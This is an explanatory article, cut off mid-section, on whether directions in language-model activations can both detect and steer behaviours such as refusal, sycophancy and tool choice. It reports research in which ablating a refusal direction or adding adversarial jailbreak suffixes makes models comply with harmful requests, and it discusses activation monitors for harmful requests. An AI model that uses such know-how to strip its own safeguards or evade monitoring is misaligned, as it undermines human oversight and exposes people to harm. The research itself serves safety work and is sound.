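# Readable and writable features in language models, and why directional interventions on behaviour depend on them

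## What it means to read and to write a feature

In language model research, a feature is a property represented in a model's internal numbers, such as that a text is in French or that the answer being written flatters the user. A feature is *readable` if an observer can detect it from those numbers, and *writable* if changing the numbers in a chosen direction changes the model's behaviour as intended. People who work on the safety of AI assistants want both, to notice bad behaviour and to stop it. Whether finding a feature once is enough for both purposes is an open empirical question. Most of the direct evidence is from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from small models whose weights anyone can download.

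### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes along the way are its *activations*. Its weights, by contrast, are set during training and stay the same from prompt to prompt.

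The activations that matter most here are in the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position that every layer takes input from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. No single entry need mean anything, because rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

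So researchers look for features in *directions*. A direction is a unit vector (a vector of length one) in the space of activations, proposed as the carrier of a feature. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, set out the idealised picture behind this, in which an activation vector x is a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is the direction of one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the text. There can be more features than entries in x if few features are active at once and all the feature directions are nearly at right angles to one another. The dot product of x with a feature's direction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the feature's strength plus some interference from the other features, which stays small because vectors nearly at right angles have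 dot products near zero. One known limitation is that a sum has no order, so a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck would get the same vector.

The simplest way to find a feature's direction is to take the *mean difference*, which is the average activation with the feature minus the average activation without it. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations to detect the feature. Its weights, scaled to length one, also give a direction. Both methods need labelled examples. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to re-express activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Each of its units is called an *SAE latent*. Humans or strong language models then have to work out what each latent stands for, as Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Unifying Interpretability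 and Control*.

### The arithmetic of reading and writing

Let h be the activation vector at one layer and one token position. Reading a feature means computing a score, w·h, for some reading vector w, and treating a high score as a sign that the feature is present.

There are two common ways to write a feature. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign. *Directional ablation* removes the component of h along v, so that h becomes h − (v·h)v. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both edits to refusal, using directions that are the difference in mean activations between prompts that call for a refusal and harmless ones. Adding the direction is meant to induce refusals, and ablating it is meant to suppress them.

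For example, let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), with v also used for reading. The score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2v, which is (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6), with a score of 0. Steering with α = 3 adds (1.8, 2.4) to h and gives (3.8, 3.4), with a score of 5.

Both edits were bound to change the score. A unit vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, so v·(h + αv) = v·h + α for every h and every unit vector v, even a meaningless one picked at random. If the reading vector w differs from v, the score changes by α(w·v), which is zero only when w and v are orthogonal. A changed score after a write is therefore no evidence that the feature is writable, which only the model's behaviour can show.

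*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a readable direction was also writable in a robot-control model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A linear probe on the activations of an early layer tracked how much of a task remained. The researchers then added just enough of the probe's direction to those activations to shift its reading by a fifth of the task. That layer's reading changed by construction, but probes on the seventeen later layers showed no change, and the movements stayed far from those that belong to the later stage of the task. The test was small (five demonstrations, with five injections each) and covered one direction at one layer, so it is evidence against that direction being writable but leaves open whether another direction in the model would have worked.

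### Testing whether a feature is readable

The first step in testing whether a feature can be read is to fit the direction on some labelled examples and use it to score held-out ones. The usual summary measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector reaches 1.

A high AUROC may reflect the words in the text more than anything in the model. Toxic messages contain slurs, which a program can find by counting words. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and on jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) for a classifier that used word frequencies and no activations. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*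 (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.97 for a similar word-based classifier. Activation probes scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher in one model and 0.03 to 0.08 higher in the other. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. Linear probes averaged 0.940, only 0.026 more than the 0.914 for plain word counts.

Some probes easily outperform classifiers based on word statistics. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the activation probe did significantly better on the evaluation data than the best of several such classifiers.

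The most careful test is in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026). Kazei tested whether activations taken before the first word of an answer predict if a model will refuse a question or confabulate, that is, answer it confidently and wrongly. Surface cues in the question could also predict this. In the smallest model, all 147 refusals came on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly every such question names a year. So Kazei trained four classifiers on the questions alone, using cues such as wording, length and subject area, and counted only the activation probe's margin over the strongest of them. The margin was 7.4 percentage points of accuracy in Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, the last of which is within the noise. The same method gave little support to the popular claim that activations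 reveal whether an answer will be correct. In Qwen3-1.7B the margin on his questions was 2.4 points, again within the noise. These margins slightly overstate the probe's advantage, because Kazei reports the best of 29 layers against the best of only four text classifiers.

Another way to catch a surface cue is to change the input and check whether the probe's reading changes accordingly. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a feature weakly decodable if a probe works on fresh examples of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer after a change to the facts that the feature depends on. On the weak test, their robot probe explained 95% of the variance in task progress. Then they swapped the object in the instruction, from a pear to an apple for instance, while keeping the camera images the same. The robot was now making no progress on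 the instructed task, but the probe's reading hardly changed. A second probe, at a deeper layer, responded to the swap once the training data included swapped instructions, but it explained only 33% of the variance on the ordinary examples.

### Testing whether a feature is writable

Tests of writing should measure the model's behaviour over a whole answer, because shortcuts can mislead. Kazei found that pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activations along a refusal direction made every answer begin like a refusal, so scoring only the first token would have suggested near-total control. But only about a third of those answers ended up as refusals, and the rest went back to answering the request. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations produced refusals at the same rate.

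The counterpart of the word-count control is a random direction of equal size. A large enough intervention disturbs a model in any direction, and the disturbance can look like an effect of the direction being tested. In a steering experiment on the model OLMo, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a random direction lowered the rate of the target outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at double that strength. Relative to the random direction, the probe's direction could raise the rate by 23.7 points or lower it by 17.8 at the lower strength, and the changes were larger at the higher strength. However, the experiment used only one random direction, and a fair control would use many.

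Writing a feature can also damage the model's output. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction with every method they tried. Ablation is risky too, because the vector it leaves may lie outside the model's normal range of activations. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that one model produced nonsense after ablation. For this reason, Bhalla and colleagues score an edit on whether the text stays coherent as well as on whether the feature appears.

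Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, combines all of this in one protocol. He computed mean differences for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and willingness to accept correction, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, he picked the layer with the largest steering effect on a validation set. He then picked the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three standard knowledge and reasoning tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, judged by the pessimistic end of each confidence interval. He kept these choices fixed and measured both behaviour and losses on fresh data.

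The behavioural gains held up very well between validation and test, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but the budgets held up less well. Of the settings that steered at all, 37.5% passed on both gain and budget with a budget of 1 point, 72.7% with 3 points and 76.8% with 5. The directions clearly beat random ones of the same size. They also beat directions built from shuffled labels and directions that disturbed unrelated output to the same degree.

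This is good evidence that mean differences can write these behaviours in models of that size, but it has limits. Raj's main measure is the probability that the model gives to one of two prepared answers, and the effects carried over unevenly to free writing. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three protected tests. So writability is a matter of degree, and a claim that a feature is writable should also report how much writing it harms the model's other abilities.

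### One vector or two

A *read/write feature* is a feature that is both readable and writable. In the strict sense, a single vector both reads and writes the behaviour, while in the loose sense, one vector reads it and another writes it. An SAE latent reads with its encoder vector and writes with its decoder vector, so it is a read/write feature in the loose sense at best, unless the two vectors coincide. A mean difference or a probe used for both reading and writing is a candidate for the strict sense.

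The strict sense is much harder to meet, as the steering half of Wu and colleagues' benchmark shows. Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. Probe directions had a detection AUROC of 0.940 but a steering score of only 0.098. Mean differences detected the concepts about as well, at 0.942, and scored 0.239 on steering, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detect a concept raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve their steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157.

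*Representation Engineering* (2023) divided this kind of research into reading and control, and warned that what works for reading may not work for control. Wattenberg and Viégas later named this gap the *predict/control discrepancy*. The best vector for predicting a behaviour turns out to differ from the best vector for steering it, perhaps because a probe can rely on correlates that have no effect on the output. The discrepancy does not by itself rule out read/write features in the strict sense, because one vector can predict and steer a behaviour reasonably well without being the best at either, and that may be enough for an application.

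Some features may also be writable but not readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 pairings of a model with a simple task, such as naming a country's capital. In 10 of them, a steering vector worked even though the answer never appeared when the researchers translated the intermediate activations into words through the model's own output layer. Only 3 pairings showed the opposite pattern, where the answer appeared but steering failed. A trained probe might have found the answer in the 10 cases, so they don't establish that a feature can be writable but unreadable.

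Elhage and colleagues use the same two verbs in an older sense, which can cause confusion. They write that each layer "reads" its input from the residual stream and "writes" its result back. In that usage, the model's own layers read and write in every forward pass, whereas here an outside observer computes the score and makes the edit. The older usage helps explain when an edit has no effect. If a later layer multiplies its input by a matrix M, then, leaving normalisation aside, an edit changes what that layer receives from Mh to Mh + αMv. If Mv is zero for every later layer and for the output, no layer "reads" along v in the older sense, and the edit does nothing, however well a probe using v performs.

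### Why defences raise the question

A *directional defence* is a safety measure that adds, removes or limits activity along a chosen direction, either at run time or in training. It might subtract a direction for deception while an assistant answers, or penalise fine-tuning (further training on new data) that pushes activations along that direction. *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual pattern, which is to find the direction of a behaviour in the activations and then use it both to detect the behaviour and to steer against it. The direction is usually chosen because the behaviour can be read from it, but the defence works only if writing to the direction also changes the behaviour. If it doesn't, the failure is hard to detect from the direction's score, because the intervention lowers that score by construction even when the behaviour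 continues.

How worried to be depends on which of three views is right. The most convenient view is that a single direction can both read and write a feature, at least for some behaviours, so a developer with a good detector may already have the direction needed to change the behaviour. A second view is that reading and writing generally need different directions, so the developer has to search separately for one to write with, judging candidates by their effect on behaviour. The third view is that a single fixed direction is often wrong for either job, because the model spreads the relevant computation over several directions or because the right edit depends on the input. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives an example of computation spread over several directions, in which a model's ability to report that someone has tampered with its activations depends partly on one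 direction and about as much on everything orthogonal to it.

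## The view that one direction can be both read and written

The theoretical case for using one direction both to read and to write a concept rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent concepts as directions in their activations. The best-known experimental support comes from work on refusal, and a 2026 study of how models choose which tool to call adds more.

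### The linear representation hypothesis

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions represent every feature a model uses, from a weak version, in which they represent some features. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The weak version has a lot of support but predicts little about any new case, because finding a direction for one feature in one model does not guarantee that there is one for another feature, or for the same feature in another model.

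Success can also depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which linear probes on a small model of the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. The probes reached 99% when the researchers used them to classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead.

The version most relevant to reading and writing is in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which notes that people used the phrase "linear representation" for three different claims. The first is that the differences between the words in pairs such as king/queen and man/woman all point the same way. The second is that a linear probe can measure a concept. The third is that adding a vector changes a concept and leaves other concepts alone. Measurement and intervention correspond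 closely to reading and writing, and the paper's formal analysis gives each its own vector.

### A vector to read with and a vector to write with

The analysis covers the last step of a language model, which turns a final activation vector λ into probabilities for the next word. Each word y in the vocabulary has a vector γ(y), and the model gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). In the log-odds of one word against another, the normalising constant cancels:

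log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose that queen minus king, woman minus man and all similar differences point along one direction, γ_W, where W is the concept of gender. Then the log-odds for every such pair are a positive multiple of λ·γ_W. So γ_W can be used to read the concept, by predicting which word of a pair is more probable under the model.

Writing a concept must also leave other concepts unchanged. Park and colleagues call two concepts *causally separable* if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable, because both English and French have words for kings and queens. Let Z be a concept that is separable from W, such as capitalisation, with its own direction γ_Z. Adding a vector λ_W to the activations changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to λ_W·γ_W, and the log-odds of "King" over "king" in proportion to λ_W·γ_Z. A vector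 that writes W without changing any separable concept therefore needs λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every separable Z. These conditions do not require λ_W to equal γ_W.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows the difference. Let γ_W = (1, 0) for gender and γ_Z = (0.6, 0.8) for capitalisation. Adding the reading vector γ_W raises the log-odds of the female word by 1, but also those of the capitalised word by 0.6. A writing vector that changes only gender must be orthogonal to γ_Z, so it points along (0.8, −0.6). Adding that vector raises the log-odds of the female word by 0.8 and leaves capitalisation unchanged.

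The reading vector γ_W in this example still writes gender, because its dot product with itself is positive. But it also affects capitalisation, and the size of this side effect depends on how much γ_W overlaps with the directions of other concepts. A read/write feature in the strict sense only needs its side effects to be tolerable, so whether γ_W qualifies is an empirical question. A trained probe may do worse than γ_W, because it can also learn correlations in its training data. If the French texts in the data were mostly about men, a gender probe could partly read language.

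### The causal inner product

The dot product γ_W·γ_Z depends on the choice of coordinates, and training does not determine a unique choice. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, leaves all the products λ·γ(y) and the model's outputs unchanged, but generally changes γ_W·γ_Z. So there is no obvious reason to think that ordinary angles between concept directions are meaningful.

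Park and colleagues therefore replace the ordinary dot product with another inner product, aᵀMb, choosing the matrix M so that causally separable concepts come out orthogonal. They call this a *causal inner product*. Their main theorem is that it turns the reading vector of each concept into its writing vector:

λ_W = Mγ_W

In the example above, one suitable M has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying it by γ_W gives (1, −0.75), which points along (0.8, −0.6) as required. A change of coordinates based on the square root of M would make the two vectors coincide.

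The theorem unifies reading and writing in this sense, which is weaker than it may sound. In the model's ordinary coordinates there are still two vectors, about 37 degrees apart in the example, and they point the same way only if M maps γ_W to a multiple of itself. The theorem provides a read/write feature in the loose sense, along with a formula for getting from one vector to the other.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalise this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a change of coordinates turns activations h into Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w is multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. A probe and a steering vector with identical entries can therefore differ after the change, unless A only rotates or reflects the space. They prove that, without an inner product, no rule for converting probes into steering vectors works in all coordinates.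 So whether a feature is read/write in the strict sense can depend on the coordinates. This need not matter to a developer who has one particular set of weights and wants to know whether one stored vector will work as both probe and steering vector.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions. For each concept, there must be enough other concepts separable from it for their directions together to span the whole space. In a model with thousands of dimensions, that means thousands of concepts. A causal inner product must also exist. To estimate one, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This assumption still leaves M with as many free parameters as the space has dimensions. They set M to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, and acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring this choice.

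Their experiments used Llama 2 7B and 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction far better than the differences between random words did. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated passages of French Wikipedia from passages of Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. The researchers used a different vector for writing than for reading. They multiplied each reading vector by their M and added the result to the final activation. After "Long live the", a strong enough push towards female made "queen" the most likely next word and dropped "king" out of the top five.

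The evidence that this M captures the structure of concepts is weaker. Park and colleagues found that most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under it, but Lee and colleagues point out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal too. The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* likewise reports that the pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. This criticism does not affect the algebra of log-odds. The theorem covers only the last layer, however, whereas people usually steer in the middle of the model, and this is a more serious limit for anyone designing a defence.

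In a follow-up from the same group, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) come closer to the strict sense. They note that the log-odds between two words can stay constant while both words lose probability to a third. They describe adding a probe vector directly to an activation as a "type mismatch". Their alternative, dual steering, uses the probe vector to set the goal but recalculates the edit at each step from the model's current word probabilities. In Gemma 3 4B and an image-and-text model, dual steering disturbed unrelated outputs less than plain addition did.

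Plain addition also often worked well when the vector was the mean difference between activations. For several concepts, it shifted probability within the relevant word pairs without moving much probability to unrelated words, although it could still change how those other words ranked. The same mean difference also worked as a probe. This is direct evidence that one ordinary vector can be used both to read and to write a concept, but it covers only the last layer and simple concepts such as verb endings.

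### One vector to monitor and control

*Representation Engineering* tried using the same vector in the middle layers both to score activations for a concept and to steer the model. The method starts with pairs of prompts that differ in the concept, for example by telling the model to be honest in one and dishonest in the other. The researchers subtract the activations within each pair and find the direction along which the differences vary most (their first principal component), which they call the *reading vector*.

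The reading vector for honesty distinguished held-out honest examples from dishonest ones with over 90% accuracy. In a set of demonstrations, adding it made models answer honestly and subtracting it made them lie. The effect was smaller on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding a reading vector raised the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat from 31.0% to 34.1% in the 7B model and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the 13B model. Contrast vectors, which the method recalculates for each input from two opposed prompts, raised accuracy to 47.9% and 54.0%, respectively.

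The researchers also used truthfulness vectors to pick answers directly, regardless of the model's own answer. Accuracy in the 7B model was 55 to 59%, depending on the examples used to build the vector. The 7B model therefore contained far more readable information about the right answers than one fixed vector brought out in its behaviour. The comparison is loose, because the researchers built the reading and writing vectors from different prompts.

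A test on memorised text used random vectors as a control, which many of the demonstrations lack. The researchers built reading vectors that separated famous quotations or literary openings from synthetic ones. Without intervention, Llama 2 13B completed famous quotations word for word 89.3% of the time. Subtracting the reading vectors cut this to 47.6% and 37.9%, while random vectors left it at 85.4% and 87.4%. Adding the reading vectors did not increase recall, so the test is evidence of writing only by subtraction.

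The piece-wise operator is the clearest use of a single vector for both reading and writing. It takes the dot product of the activation with a vector v, then adds v if the result is positive and subtracts v if it is negative. Researchers tested it on harmfulness in Vicuna 13B, with 250 harmful and 250 harmless instructions. An adversarial suffix, a string of odd text that acts as a jailbreak, had cut the model's refusals of harmful requests to 16%. The operator raised them to 83%, while the share of harmless instructions the model followed fell from 98% to 92%. Without any attack, the operator lowered that share from 94% to 88%.

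In the same work's comparison of directions for the concept of utility (how pleasant a situation is), logistic regression produced the most accurate reading vector, but adding that vector barely changed the model's output. The mean difference did best overall across reading, steering and removal. This agrees with the AXBENCH results and makes the mean difference the natural candidate for a read/write feature in the strict sense. Later work on refusal, tool choice and character traits (as persona vectors) relies on the mean difference.

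### Choosing a tool

AI agents act by calling tools, such as a function that sends an email or looks up the weather. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's choice of tool is readable and writable before it makes the call. They computed a vector for each tool by averaging the activations at the last token of two or three example prompts. To read the model's choice on a new request, they picked the tool vector with the highest cosine similarity to the request's activation (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one). To switch the call from tool a to tool b, they subtracted a's vector from b's and added a multiple of the difference to the activation.

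These two operations use nearly the same vector. Let a and b be the two tool vectors, with lengths |a| and |b|. An activation h has a higher cosine similarity to b than to a exactly when h·(b/|b| − a/|a|) is positive. If the tool vectors are about equally long, the vector in brackets points in almost the same direction as b − a, the vector used for writing.

The main test used 15 invented tools, which gave 210 ordered pairs of an original tool and a target. Across eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering at the last layer made the model call the target in 56 to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models called the target in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of equal length switched at most 3 of the 210. Many of the failures occurred because the edit affects only the first token of the tool's name. Four of the tools had names starting with "get", so at most 165 pairs could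 switch, and steering switched 72 to 99% of those.

An edit at the last layer might make the target tool's name more likely without affecting the choice of tool. To check this, Wu and colleagues compared their direction with one built from the output weights of the tool names. The output direction worked at least as well at the last layer, but their own direction switched more tool calls in the middle layers of the three models they examined. At the layers where its lead was largest, it still made 92 to 100% of its switches after they removed its components along the tools' output directions.

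They also tested naturally occurring differences by taking two requests for different tools and transferring the difference between their activations from one run to the other. At 29 layers across five models, the transfer substantially affected which tool the model preferred. The part of the difference along the steering direction produced 30 to 84% of that effect by itself. This is some of the best evidence for the one-direction view, because it suggests that the direction carries part of the model's ordinary choice, as well as giving outsiders a way to change it.

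The evidence on reading is weaker. A separate sentence encoder, which sees only the text of the request, identified the right tool about as well as the activations did, so reading the tool from the activations gives little beyond surface cues. The tool vectors did help predict mistakes. On a function-calling benchmark, models chose the wrong tool more often when a request was about equally similar to two tool vectors. This signal had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for the model's confidence in the first token of the tool's name. Comparing the probabilities of the full names worked about as well as the tool vectors but took longer to compute. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so these figures are imprecise.

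Writing was less reliable on tools from real software. On one collection, ToolBench, the eight models switched to the exact target in 23 to 37% of pairs. The edit usually moved the call to the right domain, such as finance, but could not pick out one tool within it. It never switched between near-synonyms such as sending an email and sending a message. The experiments covered only single requests, so whether steering works over a long task is still open.

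### The refusal direction

Refusal is the best-known example of a behaviour that one direction seems to control. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each template token between the instruction and the model's response. For each layer and token, they computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions.

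This gave them many candidate vectors per model. They tested the candidates on a further 32 instructions of each kind and chose one that could strongly increase or decrease refusal while changing little else. This selected for how well the vector could be used to write refusal, and doesn't establish whether it can also be used to read it.

In a test with 100 harmless requests, adding the chosen vector to the activations made the models refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

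This worked in all 13 models, which is strong evidence that refusal is writable, but the measure of refusal was crude. Any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" counted as a refusal, even if it then complied with the request. Kazei later saw answers like this in Qwen3-1.7B. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and caution that it may not hold for larger proprietary models.

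The evidence on reading comes from one model, Qwen 1.8B. On average, its activations had a much higher cosine similarity with the refusal direction for harmful instructions than for harmless ones. This result alone could reflect surface cues, because the two sets of instructions also differ in wording. A better test added suffixes to the same harmful instructions. The similarity stayed high with a random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with an adversarial suffix that bypassed the model's refusals. The instructions were as harmful as before, so the direction was tracking whether the model would refuse.

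### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

That result seems at odds with the one in *Representation Engineering*. That paper also contrasted harmful with harmless instructions, but its vector still separated the two with over 90% accuracy under an adversarial suffix that made Vicuna 13B comply with most harmful requests. If both vectors read the same feature, one should not collapse under this kind of attack while the other holds up.

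The likely explanation is that there are two features. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the answer. They focused on harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful requests had activations like those of other harmful requests, but at the end of the template, their activations resembled those of other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second.

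Zhao and colleagues then computed a mean difference at each position. The harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless instructions at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction is the difference between refused and accepted instructions at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only around 0.1. For comparison, held-out refused instructions had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and accepted ones had an average of −0.14.

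Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, but not equally well. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions do different things by following each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was meant to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction switched the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction switched the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

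The experiment rules out that the two directions are interchangeable, but it doesn't establish that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. "No" is also a common way to begin a refusal. If adding the refusal direction makes "No" more likely whatever the question, that effect could hide a change in the assessment.

The harmfulness direction can be used for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares a request's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless instructions. On harmful requests reworded to persuade the model to comply, its accuracy was 42 to 75% across the three models, against 0 to 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. It was less accurate than Llama Guard 3 on some other attacks, including jailbreak templates in Qwen2. Fine-tuning the model on up to 400 examples of harmful compliance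 changed the model's behaviour but hardly changed the detector's score for harmful requests.

### Is refusal a read/write feature in the strict sense?

One direction can probably be both read and written when the feature is the model's own disposition to refuse, at least in the small models where researchers have examined both properties. The refusal direction distinguishes requests that a model will refuse from those it will accept, and adding the same direction produces refusals. The evidence for writing is much broader than the evidence for reading, which is mostly average similarities. These show that the groups differ, but not how often a detector would make mistakes. Yao and colleagues add that Arditi and colleagues use their vector in two mathematical roles, since its length matters when they add it but not when they remove it. That calls for care in describing what the single direction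 is, but it doesn't undermine the practical result.

If the feature is also meant to cover harmful requests, so that a defence can detect them and respond by refusing, whether one direction is enough depends on the model. In Llama 3 and Vicuna, a harmfulness direction worked reasonably well for both detecting and refusing. In Llama 2 and Qwen2 it produced refusals only weakly, so a developer would do better to read with the harmfulness direction and write with the refusal direction, although that pair is a read/write feature only in the loose sense.

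The second case is more useful for defence. When a jailbreak succeeds, the model does not refuse, so a low score on the refusal direction can mean either that the request is harmless or that an attack has worked. A monitor needs the harmfulness direction to tell these apart, even though the refusal direction is the more reliable way to make the model refuse.

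## The view that reading and writing need different directions

The harmfulness and refusal directions differ because they carry two different features. A stronger view is that even for a single feature, the direction that reads it best is generally not the one that writes it best. There is a short statistical argument for this view, and most of the experiments that compare the two directions support it. These experiments also suggest that a compromise direction can sometimes both read and write a feature tolerably well.

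### The best direction to read with

Suppose a researcher has activations from texts with a feature and from texts without it. Let Δμ be the difference between the two groups' mean activations, and let Σ be the *within-class covariance*, a matrix that describes how activations vary among texts of the same kind. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the components of the activation vector h, and its other entries measure how pairs of components vary together.

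A reading vector w gives each text the score w·h. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δμ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. What matters for detection is the size of the gap relative to the spread:

d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The vector that maximises d′, and with it the AUROC, is

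w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. Under the same assumptions, a probe trained by logistic regression approaches the same direction as the training data grow. The discriminant points along Δμ if the entries of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but in general it does not.

For example, suppose the feature raises the first entry of a two-dimensional activation by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged, so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both entries have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9. A detector that uses Δμ depends only on the first entry, so its d′ is 1 and its AUROC is 0.76.

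The discriminant points along (1, −0.9) instead. The second entry carries no information about the feature by itself, but it predicts most of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry from the first keeps the gap between the class means at 1 and cuts the variance from 1 to 0.19, which raises d′ to 2.29 and the AUROC to 0.95.

### The best direction to write with

Now let B(h) be a measure of the model's behaviour as a function of the activations at one layer, such as how much more probable the model makes a true answer than a false one. For a small push of size α along a unit vector v,

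B(h + αv) ≈ B(h) + α(g·v)

where g is the gradient of B, which records how sensitive the behaviour is to each entry of h. For a given α, the push has the largest effect when v points along g.

Σ⁻¹Δμ is the best direction for reading the feature, g is the best for writing it, and Δμ may be best for neither. Σ and Δμ depend on the texts and on the layers before the edit, whereas g depends on the layers after it, so the three vectors can point in different directions.

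Suppose that in the example the later layers add the two entries, with g = (1, 0.9). A unit push along the detector then changes the behaviour by only 0.14, because it raises the first entry and lowers the second, and the two effects nearly cancel. A unit push along Δμ changes it by 1. But the later layers might instead subtract the noise, with g = (1, −0.9). This is a real possibility, because subtracting the noise would help the model detect the feature. The detector would then be the best direction for writing as well as reading.

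| Direction | AUROC as a detector | Effect of a unit push if g = (1, 0.9) | Effect of a unit push if g = (1, −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.9), the discriminant | 0.95 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.65 | 1.35 | 0.14 |

The mean difference has the same effect in both cases, so it is the safer choice when g is unknown. But a push along Δμ would do nothing if the later layers used only the second entry.

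### Filters and patterns

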